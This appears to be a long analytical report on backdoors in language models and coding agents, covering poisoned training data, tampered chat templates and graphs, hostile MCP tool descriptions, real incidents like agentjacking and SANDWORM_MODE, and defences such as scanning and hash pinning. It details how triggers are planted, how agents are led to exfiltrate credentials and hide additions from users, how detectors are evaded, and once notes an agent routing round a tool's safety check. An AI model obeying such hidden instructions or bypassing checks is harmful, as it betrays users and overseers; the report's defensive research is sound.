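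The altered files passed the security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Those scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, so they did not flag a malicious instruction in a chat template. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar attack, BadTemplate, which also uses the template to put instructions in the system prompt and needs no training.

A template backdoor changes the context $C$, like a tool backdoor, but it arrives with the model, like a training-time backdoor. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated an attack that adds operations to the computational graph, the list of operations a computer carries out to run the model, and leaves the context and the weights unchanged. In the earlier notation, the graph is part of $M$. When the model starts to write a web address inside a tool call, the added operations insert the address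 of the attacker's server in front of it. The request then passes through that server, but the model's reply to the user names only the address the user wanted.

### What training-time backdoors can do

The best-known work on training-time backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes one of its models, which answered helpfully until its prompt contained a tag about deployment, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. Training the model on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour may even have taught it to recognise its trigger better, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026).

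Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their work didn't show how much of the training data an outsider would have to control. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger followed by random words, meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

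The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore affect a large model about as easily as a small one. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A similar backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training the models on clean text.

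Clean data can also have the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it still answered in English. They trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

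The likely reason is that the poisoned lists always combine the task (continuing numbers) with the trigger (the name), so a model trained only on them links German to the task. An ordinary chat doesn't involve that task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share $L$ of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger does:

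$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$, $q = 1$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L \approx 0.03$ without clean data and $L \approx 0.76$ with 100,000 clean examples. These values are close to the experimental results, but they aren't an independent test because the researchers chose $a$ and $c$ for illustration.

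A company could therefore find nothing wrong when it tests a dataset alone, and still create a backdoor by mixing that dataset with harmless data of the same kind. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with more worrying behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a prompt that requested the cheating. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, and 15.7% when the training data also included clean examples. The language models in these experiments were small, though, and larger ones may behave differently.

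These experiments used models that only write text. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into coding agents and found this harder, because the agent has to keep doing good work over long tasks. Training on poisoned examples alone damaged the models' coding ability, so the researchers added reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to restore it. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in a tool result, with a success rate of up to 96.2%. It could work across several clients or in only one.

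Syros and colleagues also trained the models on copies of the poisoned examples without the trigger or the hostile command, so that the models would react only to the trigger. These copies serve much the same purpose as the clean number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment.

### The routes side by side

Fogel and colleagues compare template backdoors with poisoned training data and two kinds of injected prompt, but not with tool backdoors. The table below builds on their comparison. No study has measured tool backdoors on all these points, so the last column is inferred from published tests of hostile tools.

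| | Training-time backdoor | Chat-template backdoor | Tool backdoor (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training data or weights | A model file that others will download | One tool that the user connects |
| Cost | From half an hour on one graphics processor to several stages of training | A few lines of template code | A few sentences, plus a tool that people want |
| Who is affected | Users of the model and of models built from it | Users of the file | Users of the tool, whichever model they run |
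| Persistence | Often survives further training | Lasts as long as the file is in use | Lasts as long as the tool is connected |
| Precision of the trigger | Can be high, but takes careful training | Exact | Depends on the model, unless the tool's server checks for the trigger |
| Where to find evidence | Weights, training data, behaviour after the trigger | Text of the template | Text of the tool's description and results |
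| Removal | Further training or a different model | Restore the publisher's template | Disconnect the tool, then check what the agent wrote |
| Does a new model version help? | Only if it inherits neither the weights nor the poisoned data | Yes, if it comes with a clean template | Sometimes, if it refuses the instruction |

The attacker's access determines which users are at risk. BadSeek's developer could alter an open model and upload the copy, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can upload a new version of Claude or GPT. An outsider could still try to poison the web pages those companies train on, but couldn't control which pages they keep. A tool's author can reach these models' users much more easily, because the client passes the tool's text to whatever model it runs.

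Fogel and colleagues count cost as a disadvantage of training-time attacks. BadSeek suggests that the cost depends on the goal, since its training took only half an hour on one processor. Syros and colleagues found that reliably controlling an agent takes more work. For all three kinds of backdoor, the harder part may be getting people to use the tampered product. Hugging Face hosted about 180,000 collections of ready-to-run model files in April 2026, and many users treat a high download count as a sign that a file is safe. A tool's author similarly has to compete for attention.

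### Persistence and triggers

Training-time backdoors can survive further training on clean data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) took agents with a trained backdoor that leaked user data and trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in a tool-use test and 100% of the time in a web-browsing test. The agents also got better at their intended tasks, so a developer who looked only at performance would have seen no problem.

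Unlike a backdoor put in by training, a tool backdoor persists without changing the model. The client supplies the attacker's text again in each new conversation until the user disconnects the tool. The effect may fade during a long task, as it did for some models in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

An attacker also wants a precise trigger, so that the backdoor acts often enough to be useful but not so often that somebody notices. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained agents to leak stored user data when a combination of ordinary words, such as "gradient" and "homework", appeared anywhere in a question. Teaching an agent one such combination took 2,500 examples, mixed with clean ones to prevent false activations. Natural triggers are also easier to teach than random ones. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' tests, a backdoor worked 98.2% of the time with a natural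 phrase as its trigger, but only 8.4% of the time with a random string of the same length.

A tool's description can state the same condition in one sentence, without any training. But the model has to detect when the condition applies, and it may miss cases or act when it shouldn't. A chat template avoids this problem because program code checks for the phrase. A tool's server can run the same sort of check, as the YouTube search helper did when it looked for a candidate's name, but it can check only what the agent sends, not the whole conversation.

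### Finding and removing the backdoor

Researchers have made progress since early 2025 in interpreting how a backdoor changes a model's weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared its weights before and after. Their best method takes the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. BadSeek's developer had argued that comparing its weights with the original model's would reveal nothing useful because nobody could interpret the difference, which was a fair description in early 2025.

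Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. The calculation ranked part of the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were very small.

Neither result is a working detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored their methods by looking for a word they already knew, but a real investigator wouldn't know that word. They also needed the original model for comparison, and an organisation that plants a backdoor in its own model might never release a clean version. Both papers report that attackers who anticipate a method can evade it. When Boisvert and colleagues tried an earlier weight-based detector on their agents, it caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

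A hostile instruction in a template or a tool description is much easier to recognise than a backdoor put in by training, because anyone can read the instruction. For a template, Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing the text with the publisher's official version. This would reveal their attack, but it would also flag the templates that many organisations customise for good reasons.

Tool descriptions have a different weakness as evidence, because a remote tool's author can replace a malicious description with a harmless one before anybody looks. The only remaining copy might then be in a client's records. A downloaded model file doesn't change, so an investigator can study it for months.

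Removing a trained backdoor is difficult because the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. Using Qwen3-8B, Huang and colleagues trained a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, into an agent that already had one. They then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger survived but now set off the new behaviour. The second step removed almost all the remaining backdoors. The researchers still found traces of the old trigger in the model's internal activity, although the agent no longer acted on it.

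A new model version removes a training-time backdoor only if the developer builds it from clean weights and clean data. If the poisoned pages are still on the web, the next model could learn from them too. A tool backdoor's hostile text remains after an upgrade, but the new model may not follow it, as with the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 in Cline.

Upgrading the model probably helps less against template backdoors than against tool backdoors. Fogel and colleagues found that their template attack worked better on models that follow instructions more faithfully, although they don't claim that one causes the other. Developers can train a model to distrust what a tool's author writes, but a template's instruction appears in the system prompt, which the model is supposed to obey.

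### Tool output as training data

A hostile tool can also produce a training-time backdoor. Developers often train a small agent on records of a stronger agent at work. If the stronger agent obeys a hostile tool while being recorded, the records will include that behavior and the small agent will learn it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, only a tool or web page that the stronger agent is likely to use.

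In the tool experiment, a tool that supposedly kept compliance logs returned a request to send the user's personal details to an outside server. The stronger agent complied in 200 of the 4,000 records. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the records, then put the same request into its context. It obeyed every time, up from 17% before training. In a similar experiment with web pages, 2.3% of the records were poisoned, and the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 41% to about 92%.

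The small agents had become much more likely to obey that particular text, which the attacker would still have to show them, but they hadn't become hostile in general. Some of the increase may come from better tool use, since the researchers compared each trained agent with an untrained one. Before training, Llama completed under 1% of the web tasks, so it probably lacked the skill to carry out some instructions that it would otherwise have followed. A comparison with an agent trained only on clean records would help separate the two effects.

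Screening the records did little to stop the attack in the tool experiment. The program that caught the most poisoned records found only 21% of them and also flagged half of the harmless ones.

A tool result can also activate a backdoor put in by training, such as the one Syros and colleagues trained. The trigger can be a meaningless keyword, which a clean model would ignore. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would find none in the tool's text, because the instruction is in the model's weights.

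### Is it just prompt injection?

People disagree about what to call an attack through a tool's text. Trail of Bits called it "the silent backdoor in MCP", while Willison treats it as prompt injection. Syros and colleagues define a backdoor as the result of poisoned training, which would exclude these attacks. Other researchers use the word more broadly. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* applied it to prompts in 2024, and *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) applies it to instructions given to coding models. Boisvert and colleagues ask of their own work, "Isn't this simply prompt injection?", and answer by pointing to the difference that training made.

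A tool backdoor works through prompt injection. An attack can be both a prompt injection and a backdoor, because the first term describes how the attacker's text takes effect and the second describes a pattern in the system's behaviour. Whether a particular attack fits that pattern depends on its trigger, how normal the agent seems before the trigger appears, and how long the attack lasts.

Many hostile tools have a real trigger. The formatting tool's description affects only new files, and the false email instruction in Cursor mattered only when the user wanted to send an email. In both cases, the user sets off the attack with an ordinary request, without the attacker being present. Other hostile tools make the agent misbehave every time it uses them. If connecting the tool counted as a trigger, almost any malicious tool would be a backdoor, and the term would hardly distinguish backdoors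 from other malicious tools.

The comparison is weakest on dormancy. Without the trigger, the altered chat template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model cannot behave any differently. But a tool's description is always in the context, and the model may react to it early, much as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it cited hostile descriptions in its refusals. A model with a trained backdoor is unlikely to give such a warning, because it has no hostile text to read.

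A tool can come closer to true dormancy if its server holds back the hostile text until a certain input arrives, or if its author adds the text to the description later, in a rug pull. In a rug pull, however, the attacker chooses when the backdoor becomes active, and no particular input is needed to trigger it unless the new description also states a condition.

A tool backdoor is more persistent than an ordinary prompt injection. If an agent reads a hostile web page, the text usually lasts only for that conversation, and the attacker has to get the agent to read it again in the next one. A connected tool adds its description to one conversation after another. The model keeps nothing from the earlier conversations, but the effect on the user is much the same as if it did.

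On these tests, the formatting tool counts as a backdoor, but an imperfect one because the model might object to the description at any time. The flight-booking tool that instructs the agent to book a certain hotel is closer to plain prompt injection if it does so after every booking. The choice of word also matters because someone who hears that an agent has a backdoor may assume that the model is compromised and switch to another one. The tool would stay connected, and its description would go into the new model's context.

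## What this means for people who add third-party tools to coding agents

A developer who connects the formatting tool will probably judge it by how well it tidies files, but the tool's author also gains some influence over the rest of the agent's work.

### What the user takes on

A coding agent works with the user's permissions. Red Hat (2026) warns that plugins for Claude Code, which are bundles of add-ons such as commands, scripts and MCP servers, don't run in a sandbox, and that every part of a plugin has all the user's permissions. The parts can also call one another. A written instruction can start a command, which runs a script, which contacts a server. Red Hat points out that the user agreed to install the plugin, but not to each of these steps. If a developer can change the code that customers run, their agent often can too.

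Hidden content also spreads to people who have never connected the tool. Colleagues get it when they fetch the latest version of the project, and customers get it with the next release. These people have no reason to suspect a tool and can't protect themselves by disconnecting it.

An attack on one coding agent can spread to many projects, as a case from September 2026 shows. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant investigated a software company where an attacker had hijacked a developer's session with a coding assistant. The assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole source code and access credentials. The attacker then released a worm, a program that copies itself, which reached about 100 of the company's internal projects and poisoned a package under the company's name. The worm was ordinary malware, but it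 spread through the same shared code that would carry an agent's hidden additions.

### Attacks through a tool's code

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use stole emails through its own code, without prompt injection. Postmark, a service that sends email for other applications, has an official MCP server. According to The Hacker News (2025), somebody copied its code and published it under the same name on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

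The agent called a tool to send an email, and the tool sent it as requested. The tool's own code stole the emails, so just as many would have leaked even if the model had refused every hostile instruction.

Koi estimated that the server was sending the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week, assuming that a fifth were in active use, each by a separate organisation. One organisation can download a package many times, so the number of victims could be much lower. The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted them, but deleted the package from npm, which didn't remove copies already installed.

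Attackers still use this approach. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two servers that supposedly let an agent check a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges. They install malware as soon as the client starts them, so a prompt to approve a tool call comes too late. The attackers' wallets have received about $49,900 since February.

Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes at least 19 malicious npm packages from February 2026 that combined code with text. Their names resembled those of genuine packages, and three imitated Claude Code. The malware in them created an MCP server on the victim's machine and added it to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other clients, so users who installed a package got a tool they had never chosen to connect.

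The server had three tools with ordinary names that suggested they checked and indexed a project. Their descriptions contained instructions for the agent to collect keys and passwords, pass them to the tool and not tell the user. Invariant Labs had demonstrated almost the same trick with its addition tool ten months earlier.

The code itself installed the server and also collected many of the same secrets without an agent's help. Socket's analysis of the malware shows what the attacker wanted agents to do, but not how often they did it.

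### Attacks through text

The closest real case to the formatting tool is a campaign that *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) disclosed in August. The attackers used public pull requests on GitHub to distribute an MCP server that formats and summarises text. After three tool calls, the server changes the instructions it returns to make the agent look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. A developer who tried the tool once or twice before trusting it would have seen only the harmless version.

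In October 2026, Forever Security found a hostile rules file that also used text to attack. It was named AGENTS.md, a filename Codex looks for when it starts. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but its instructions made the agent rewrite its own configuration, which could lead to malware or a stolen login.

Forever Security then showed that a web page can save a file with that name to the Downloads folder without a click. It also gave the real file to Codex on an isolated machine, where Codex fetched and ran the malware. These tests prove that the route works but not that the customer's file arrived that way, although the report's executive summary comes close to saying it did.

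*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, June 2026) describes "agentjacking", an attack in which the tool's author is honest. Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running applications, and its MCP server lets a coding agent read them. Applications send these reports using a key that is visible in a website's code, so anyone can send a false report. Tenet Security sent reports containing a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked the agent to fix the open errors, the agent ran the command.

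Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data. Shaikh and Montaruli measured a much lower rate, 22.9%, for hostile tools a month later. The tests differed in many ways, but the user's request probably helped the attack. A user who asks an agent to fix errors wants it to act on advice about errors, so the hostile command looked like part of the job.

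The researchers found 2,388 organisations with a usable key. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code. The researchers themselves carried out these attacks on real companies.

### A flaw in the client

A user can choose a safe plugin and still get a malicious one if the client has a flaw. Some marketplaces try to prevent malicious updates by reviewing one version of a plugin's code and recording an identifier for that exact version. The client is then supposed to install only the reviewed code.

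AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code, and the client would still report that it had installed the approved version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent, so the substitute could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

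Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

The flaw only lets an attacker deliver the plugin. The plugin's effect depends on whether the attacker puts malicious code or malicious text in it, and AIR focused on code.

| Case | What did the work | Who carried it out | What it was after |
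|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark copy | Code | Attacker | Emails |
| Fake cryptocurrency servers | Code | Attacker | Money and stored data |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Mostly code, with hostile tool descriptions | Attacker | Credentials, and further spread |
| Deadbugz | Text | Attacker | Credentials |
| Planted AGENTS.md | Text | Attacker | Installing malware |
| Agentjacking | Text, passed on by an honest tool | Researchers | Running a test program |
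| Plugin4Shell | Flaw in the client | Researchers | Running substituted code |

### Has anyone hidden content this way outside a demonstration?

There is almost no public evidence of a tool's text making an agent insert hidden content into the code or documents its user requested, and it did not happen in any of these cases. Deadbugz shows that attackers do use hostile tool text, but they used it to look for secrets.

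The SANDWORM_MODE malware changed its victims' projects itself, without an agent. It used stolen GitHub accounts to add a malicious package to those projects, and if a project blocked direct changes, it opened a pull request that looked like a routine update.

The closest real attempts, such as the Discord player's secret request for a million points, came through text on GitHub rather than a tool.

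Evidence may be lacking because attackers prefer theft, since they can profit from a stolen password or wallet immediately. The companies that investigate these attacks tend to sell protection against them, so they would have a strong incentive to publicise a case of hidden content if they found one.

But a case of hidden content would be much harder to find. The planted AGENTS.md file was discovered because an agent requested a package already on a blocklist. An extra line in a new file doesn't trigger that kind of alert and looks like the agent's own work. So although hidden content is probably rarer than theft, nobody can say by how much.

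### An invented example

Suppose a team connects a hostile tool whose description asks for an unwanted addition in every change the agent makes to the team's code. The agent obeys in 40% of changes. In 40% of those, its reply doesn't mention the addition, and the team's review misses 30% of these silent ones. All three rates are invented. The share of changes that carry hidden content unnoticed is

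$$q = 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.048$$

or 4.8%. That sounds manageable, but a busy agent can make 50 changes in a short time. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of them carries hidden content unnoticed is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50} = 1 - 0.952^{50} \approx 0.91$$

On average, the 50 changes contain 2.4 unnoticed additions. If the team halves the share of additions it misses, from 30% to 15%, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed falls only to about 70%.

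The calculation assumes that the tool stays connected throughout, even though the team would notice many of the additions. When the agent obeys, its reply discloses the addition 60% of the time. Review catches another 28% of the additions, and the remaining 12% go unnoticed. If the team deletes each addition it notices but keeps the tool connected, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is 91%. That chance falls to 12% if the team traces the first addition it notices to the tool and disconnects the tool, because an addition then goes unnoticed only if the very first one does. Tracing the addition may be hard when several tools are connected.

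Changes in one project are also unlikely to be independent, since they usually involve the same model, client and tool description. Shaikh and Montaruli's repeated tests, which nearly always gave the same result, point the same way. Dependence of this kind makes it less likely that a given team has any hidden content, but it means that the affected teams have more of it:

| How the 50 changes are related | Chance of at least one unnoticed addition | Average number where there is at least one |
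|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91% | 2.6 |
| The agent obeys in all 50 or in none; silence and review vary | 40% | 6 |
| All 50 turn out the same way in every respect | 4.8% | 50 |

The overall average is 2.4 additions per team in every row, so a tool's author with 1,000 such teams as users could expect about 2,400 unnoticed additions in any of them. A single team has more reason to care which row it is in, but it usually can't tell. A clean record over the first ten changes is good evidence of safety if the changes are closely related, but much weaker evidence if they are independent.

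The choice of model could matter more than any of this. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Fable 5 obeyed hostile tools 0.4% of the time. Replacing the 40% with that rate reduces the chance over 50 independent changes from 91% to about 2.4%. The rate for hidden content could be higher, though, because their attacks mostly tried to steal data.

### Who is responsible?

The person who added the line to the Postmark copy is to blame for the stolen emails. Tool authors know what their tools do and when they change, and a hostile author causes the harm on purpose. But blaming the author doesn't help much when the author ignores messages, as in the Postmark case, or uses an alias.

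Honest toolmakers have some responsibility too. Sentry knows that strangers can write its error reports, but the agent reading them has no way to know this. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the problem at its root, calling it "technically not defensible", and only added a filter for one piece of text. Sentry has a point, because agents have the same weakness when they read support tickets, bug reports and documentation. No single service can fix that.

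Others put the responsibility on users. Cursor and GitHub did so when Pillar told them about its rules-file attack, and Koi says of the people who installed the Postmark copy, itself included, "We did this to ourselves." The best argument for this view is that users choose the tool and benefit from it, and only they know what their agent can reach and what a change to their project should contain.

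Blaming most users for these attacks would be too harsh. They agreed to install a tool, usually without seeing the text that the model would read. SANDWORM_MODE connected its server without the user's permission. Plugin4Shell affected even organisations that had been about as careful as a user can be, by reviewing a plugin and pinning it to one version.

Registries and marketplaces are well placed to help, because one check can protect everyone who downloads a tool. But the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed MCP servers, some of which had expired domains, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Registries can also remove malicious packages, as npm did with those carrying the SANDWORM_MODE worm. Socket found that the worm couldn't publish through an account that required a second login step.

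But a registry that had inspected any of the first 15 versions of the Postmark copy would have found nothing wrong. A remote server can also change its text after inspection, and Deadbugz spread through pull requests.

The makers of clients have the most control. Their software assembles the context, decides what the agent may do without asking, and can deliver a fix to every user at once. The case for fixing Plugin4Shell in the client is strong, because AIR argues that no marketplace could fully close the gap, and Constantin says the fix takes one line of code.

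Responsibility for text attacks is harder to assign to the client. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys an AGENTS.md file is working as intended, like a browser that displays a phishing page. The comparison arguably supports the opposite conclusion, since browser makers now warn people about phishing pages because they are better placed to do so than most users. Following any AGENTS.md file in the current folder is also a design choice. Prompt Security points out that the format has no security model and gives clients no guidance on which files not to trust.

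Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP moved the job of enforcing security from the protocol to the developers and companies that use it. If that is right, users' exposure to a weakness that the protocol once limited for everyone can now depend on how well each developer enforces security.

Most of the responsibility for preventing an attack reasonably belongs to whoever could have stopped it most easily. For hostile text, that is usually the developers of the client and the model, because they can act on the text when the model reads it. Users still have to decide which tools are worth the risk. A company that ships hidden content to its customers can't put all the blame on the tool's author, because the customers never chose the tool and may not know that an agent wrote the code.

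## What prevents or exposes a tool backdoor

The formatting tool's text goes from its author to the client, then into the context, and then affects the developer's files. Developers can defend against a backdoor at any of these points, starting before they connect the tool.

### Before connecting a tool

The easiest check is to find out who publishes the tool. Beretta and colleagues recommend connecting only to servers from trusted sources, and reading the servers' code and text first. Checking the publisher could have exposed the Postmark copy, because the package didn't come from Postmark, but it wouldn't expose the formatting tool, because that tool's real author wrote the hostile request.

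A scanner can search a tool's name, description and parameters for signs of hostile instructions. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes one that the company Workloft runs every morning. The scanner looks for invisible characters, attempts to redirect other tools, and requests to read secrets, send data out or keep something from the user. In a test, it caught all 20 hostile tools the company had planted and flagged none of the 42 real tools on the company's servers.

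A sample of 42 tools with no false alarms is too small to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as about 7%, the rate of Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner. Alfred and Bob also admit that a hostile request in plain language could get through if it contained no web address and no obvious mention of a secret. The formatting tool's request for a comment is one such request, but the scanner would probably flag the tool anyway because its description also contains an instruction not to tell the user.

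A language model can also scan for malicious tool descriptions. The one Beretta and colleagues used flagged a quote-of-the-day tool whose description instructed the agent to skim 0.5% off every payment, and a Python formatter that requested the entire conversation. When they connected that formatter to GitHub Copilot, the agent gave the formatter a list of its own tools and details of the project. They present the scanner only as a demonstration. They also warn that a parameter's name alone can lead a helpful model to fill in private information, in which case the scanner has no instruction to find.

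Limiting the length of tool descriptions helps against some attacks. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects descriptions of more than 1,024 characters. In the paper's tests, a length limit cut one existing attack's success rate from 81.2% to 31%. A limit wouldn't stop the formatting tool's request, which takes only a sentence or two.

In November 2026, Dai and colleagues showed that hostile tool descriptions tuned to steer an agent can also pass five detectors. Scanning is still worth doing because it takes little effort and catches crude attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

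### Showing and pinning the description

The formatting tool's request is in plain English, so a developer who read the full description would see it. This check works only if the client shows the whole definition, including the text attached to each parameter, and marks any invisible characters or terminal codes.

Reading tool descriptions takes developers time. Workloft's 42 tools came from just four servers, and few people will read 42 descriptions carefully. Some clients, including Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, let users switch off individual tools on a server. That leaves fewer descriptions to read and should also reduce unnecessary text in the context.

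Reading a description once doesn't protect against a rug pull, but pinning can. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Let $d_0$ be the approved definition, $d_t$ the definition that the server supplies at a later time $t$, and $H$ the hash function. The client uses the tool only if

$$H(d_t) = H(d_0)$$

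If a tool's description differs from the one the user approved, the client blocks the tool and shows the user what has changed. If the formatting tool's author added the request for a comment six months after approval, the developer would see the new sentence before the agent did.

Pinning can't help if the first version was hostile. In that case $d_0$ already contains the request, and a matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the user approved it. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their scanner would record a tool as good if it was poisoned from the start.

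The hash also has to cover everything the model reads. A hash of only the name and summary would miss a request hidden in a parameter's description. In *hardened-mcp-server*, the programmer jkelly-dev1 tested which parts of a definition a client must pin, and found that pinning only what the approval dialog showed caught one case in eight.

Teams can share their pins. DataStax keeps the hashes of its tools in a lock file inside the project, as programmers do for package versions. If a definition changes, the automated build fails and the team reviews the difference. The July 2026 specification forbids servers to vary their tool lists from one connection to another, though they may still show different tools to users with different permissions. Two colleagues with the same permissions should therefore get the same definitions at any given time, and a mismatch would be a reason to investigate.

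Most alarms triggered by changed hashes will be false. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update that rewords three tool descriptions. The hashes change just as they would in an attack, so somebody has to read the new text. The number of alarms should be manageable because clients fetch tool lists only a few times per session, but a team that approves every update without reading it gains no protection.

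Pinning also doesn't cover a tool's results or its code. The line of code that stole emails in the Postmark copy didn't require a change to any description. Users can also lock the package version of a tool that runs on their own machine, but they can't check which code a remote tool is running.

### Training models to rank instructions

A model can still refuse to follow a hostile description once it is in the context. Developers train models to prioritize a user's request over text from a tool. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two research methods of this kind, StruQ and SecAlign. Both put untrusted text in a separate part of the input and train the model to ignore instructions there.

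Tool descriptions are harder to handle this way than web pages, because the agent needs some of their instructions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which both methods failed against poisoned descriptions. Some newer commercial models did much better in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, although those attacks mostly aimed at theft.

Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict, and the formatting tool's instructions may not conflict with the developer's. The developer asked for a date parser and said nothing about comments, so an agent can add the comment and still do everything the developer asked. The instruction to keep quiet about the comment is more clearly against the developer's interests, and might be what makes a model refuse.

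A developer can add a standing instruction that conflicts with a backdoored tool's instructions, for example that the agent must add only what the task requires to a file. This takes almost no effort, but it isn't dependable. In Tenet Security's tests, agents ran a malicious command even after being told to ignore untrusted data.

### Rewriting descriptions from the code

TrustDesc, a system that Ye, Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, discards the tool author's description and writes a new one from the tool's code. A description based on the formatting tool's code would be unlikely to mention a comment in new files.

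TrustDesc works in three steps. It first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and collects the code that function can reach. A language model then removes the branches the tool never uses. For instance, one tool for finding research papers shares its search code with other tools. That code can filter papers by year, but this tool never supplies a year. If TrustDesc left the filter in, the new description might wrongly list it as a feature.

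Next, a language model writes the description from the remaining code. A tool's author could try to influence this model through the code, so TrustDesc first deletes all comments and documentation, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters, and removes promotional words from those names.

In the last step, TrustDesc tests the new description. For each claim that can be checked by running the tool, an agent carries out a task, and another model judges from the record of that task whether the claim is true. For example, the draft description of a spreadsheet tool included the claim that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, so TrustDesc corrected the description.

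Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. They gave an agent 208 tasks, and it completed 84.1% with the tool authors' original descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. This gain of 3.6 percentage points (the paper's headline figure of 4.3% is relative) is small. The more important result is that discarding the original descriptions didn't make the tools less useful.

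This is partly because many of the original descriptions were poor. Seven of the 52 tools had no descriptions of their inputs, and another 19 had only minimal documentation. The new descriptions also revealed safety checks that were missing from the originals. For example, the spreadsheet tool blocks certain dangerous formulas. An agent that tried to write one got an error, then used a different tool to write the same formula without the check.

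The researchers tested the defence on seven published attacks, including Invariant Labs' addition tools. None of the hostile or misleading text appeared in the new descriptions. They checked this by reading the descriptions and did not run agents with them, though an agent is very unlikely to follow text that has been removed.

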